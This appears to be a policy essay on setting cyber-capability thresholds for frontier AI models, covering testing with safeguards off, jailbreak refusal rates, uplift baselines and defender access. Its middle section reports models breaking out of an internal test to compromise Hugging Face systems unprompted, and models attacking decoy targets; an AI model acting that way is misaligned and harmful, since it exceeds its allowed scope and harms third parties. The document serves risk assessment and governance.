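Hosted and downloadable models need different margins. If someone builds a better tool for a hosted model, the developer can retest the model and tighten its safeguards. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back, so the margin has to cover every improvement attackers might make for as long as they use it.

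### Safeguards on and off

Most threshold tests measure a model with its safeguards off or reduced, so the results reflect its capability rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it. OpenAI's published Astra scores come from Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders, not the default product.

| Version tested | Who could use it | What the result helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | The developer's staff and testers, or a thief with a copy of the model | Whether the model crossed, and how securely to keep it |
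| Access for approved defenders | Vetted security workers | How strictly to vet and monitor them |
| Default product | Any customer | Whether a general release is acceptable |

The first row matters even if the developer never releases the model. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cyber test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were "operating with reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the incident, but that they were off for the test.

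Models can also behave better as they become more capable. OpenAI later recreated the test with decoy targets. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of runs, while the more capable Astra never did. A threshold based only on ability would rank Astra as more dangerous. That is right for a malicious user with full access, but may be wrong for accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

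For the default product, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate is hard to convert into a risk. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59 percent of the time. Building an exploit takes many requests, though, and OpenAI's other systems may catch a user the model doesn't refuse. But an attacker who finds a method that works can use it again.

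Repeating the threshold test on the default product would be more informative. Testers would get the same patches and a fixed number of hours to bypass the safeguards, and would count full exploits. If they completed eight of 21 with safeguards off and none with them on, the true rate for the default product could still plausibly be as high as about 15 percent, so this test also needs a large sample.

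### Fixed levels or uplift over existing tools

A fixed level, such as success on 50 percent of kernel patches, is simple to test and doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model. Critics argue that a model adds little danger if attackers can already do the same with another model, especially an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

Google DeepMind partly accepts this. It measures its threshold against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

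Small additions are a problem because they accumulate. Suppose an open-weight model exploits 30 percent of patches, and three companies then release models that exploit 38, 46 and 54 percent. Each adds eight percentage points to what was already available, so a rule that allowed additions of up to ten points would require no new safeguards for any of them. Yet the share of patches attackers could exploit would have risen from 30 to 54 percent.

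Anthropic's policy makes the argument harder to use casually. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic has to publish the comparison and explain its role. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, have to approve the report. But the policy has no cyber threshold, so it's unclear how much these requirements would constrain a decision about cyber risk.

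The critics are right that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model is free to download. That is a reason to consider other models when choosing safeguards, after a fixed test has measured what the new model can do. Showing that two models are equally capable also requires evidence from full exploits, not just crashes, on the same targets with the same budget.

### Baselines that change over time

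Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions, counts a technique as severe only if it gives attackers more than they can already get, or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources they need. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the scheme uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Finding the flaw before its disclosure in 2021 would have been a major gain for an attacker, but there would be no gain now because ordinary scanners can find it.

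That makes sense for a single jailbreak, since an attacker with an easier route wouldn't need it. But for a capability threshold, a moving baseline has the same weakness as a comparison with competitors. If evaluators measure each model's uplift against the previous year's models, total uplift can grow without limit while every annual figure stays small.

A fixed baseline avoids this, and developers have chosen different ones. OpenAI uses 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and the baseline in Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons appears to be the best AI models of 2023. But fixed baselines become harder to measure over time. An exploit developer who has worked with AI for three years may be slower without it than a similar person was in 2016, which would exaggerate the uplift. Someone working without AI can also use guides and tools that other people made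 with it, which would hide some of the uplift.

Testers should measure how long the tasks take humans now, and keep the tasks. When a new set replaces them, testers can run an older model on both sets to see how much harder the new set is. Developers could then report uplift over the fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and uplift over current tools to help choose the response.

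### Benefits for defenders

A threshold that restricts a model also keeps it from people who would use it to fix software. OpenAI argues that AI can give defenders an advantage for a brief period, and that governments and AI companies should give them access to advanced models. In November it released, through its Daybreak programme, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes.

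When a model crosses the threshold, its developer can give vetted defenders access first instead of withholding it from everyone. But vetting takes time, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Small open-source projects may have more trouble getting access than large companies, even though they have fewer people to fix flaws by hand.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for a model at its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence could offset the harm from a stolen copy. That reasoning depends on flaws being fixed quickly, and the backlog of unpatched reports is a reason to doubt that they are.

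The balance also differs between stages, because defenders usually need a proof of concept to fix a flaw, while attackers need a full exploit. Safeguards that allow searching for flaws and triggering them but restrict the later steps would therefore preserve much of the benefit to defenders. But a full exploit can also help defenders by showing a doubtful vendor that a flaw is serious. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Anthropic's safeguards for its Fable 5 model use similar distinctions, sorting requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign.

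### One stage or a whole attack

An exploit test covers only one stage of an attack. People who prefer tests of whole attacks argue that a model could pass an exploit threshold without making many attacks possible, because the other stages would still hold attackers back.

But an attacker may already be able to carry out the other stages. A ransomware group that knows how to move through a network and collect a payment may lack only the exploit. The single-stage test is the relevant one for that group, because a model that provides the exploit could help it a great deal.

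Simulations of whole attacks also have gaps. For example, most of those published so far have no active defenders. Simulations also allow few repetitions, while an exploit test can include a hundred targets that a computer checks automatically.

Under OpenAI's wording, a model can reach Critical through either zero-day exploits or novel attacks from start to finish. OpenAI's published case for Astra rested on exploits. Developers could sensibly use exploit tests as the alert, then study whole attacks to decide which safeguards the model needs. The main advantage of the simpler exploit tests is that developers can run them early and often, and they would lose it by waiting for a convincing simulation of a whole attack before taking any precautions.

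### Reviewing a threshold when duplicates or prices change

A threshold that made sense in 2026 may be wrong a year later, and rediscovery rates and prices can show when to review it. The trigger levels in the table are suggestions.

| Change that prompts a review | Other possible causes | Direct test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate reports for a major browser double from 18 to 36 per 100 originals | More people searching, one system filing the same flaw repeatedly | Several models search the same new code, and testers compare the confirmed flaws |
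| Google pays for five full Chrome chains in a year | Easier rules, more teams competing | Models and people attempt new chains with equal budgets |
| Prices for reliable N-day exploits halve, at the same time since the fix | Weaker demand, more fraudulent sellers | Models attempt every patch from a recent two-month period |

A review might change different parts of the threshold, depending on what it finds. More duplicates would mean that private zero-days don't last as long, so a developer might worry less about attackers who store them and more about those who attack immediately. Falling N-day prices would suggest that the $6,000 budget no longer matches what attackers pay for the same result.

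Neither duplicates nor prices can show that a particular model has crossed the threshold, because both reflect every tool in use and prices also depend on much besides difficulty. They will change only after many people have started using a model, so steady figures don't show that a model limited to a few testers is below the threshold. A developer can, however, test a new model on 140 patches before releasing it.
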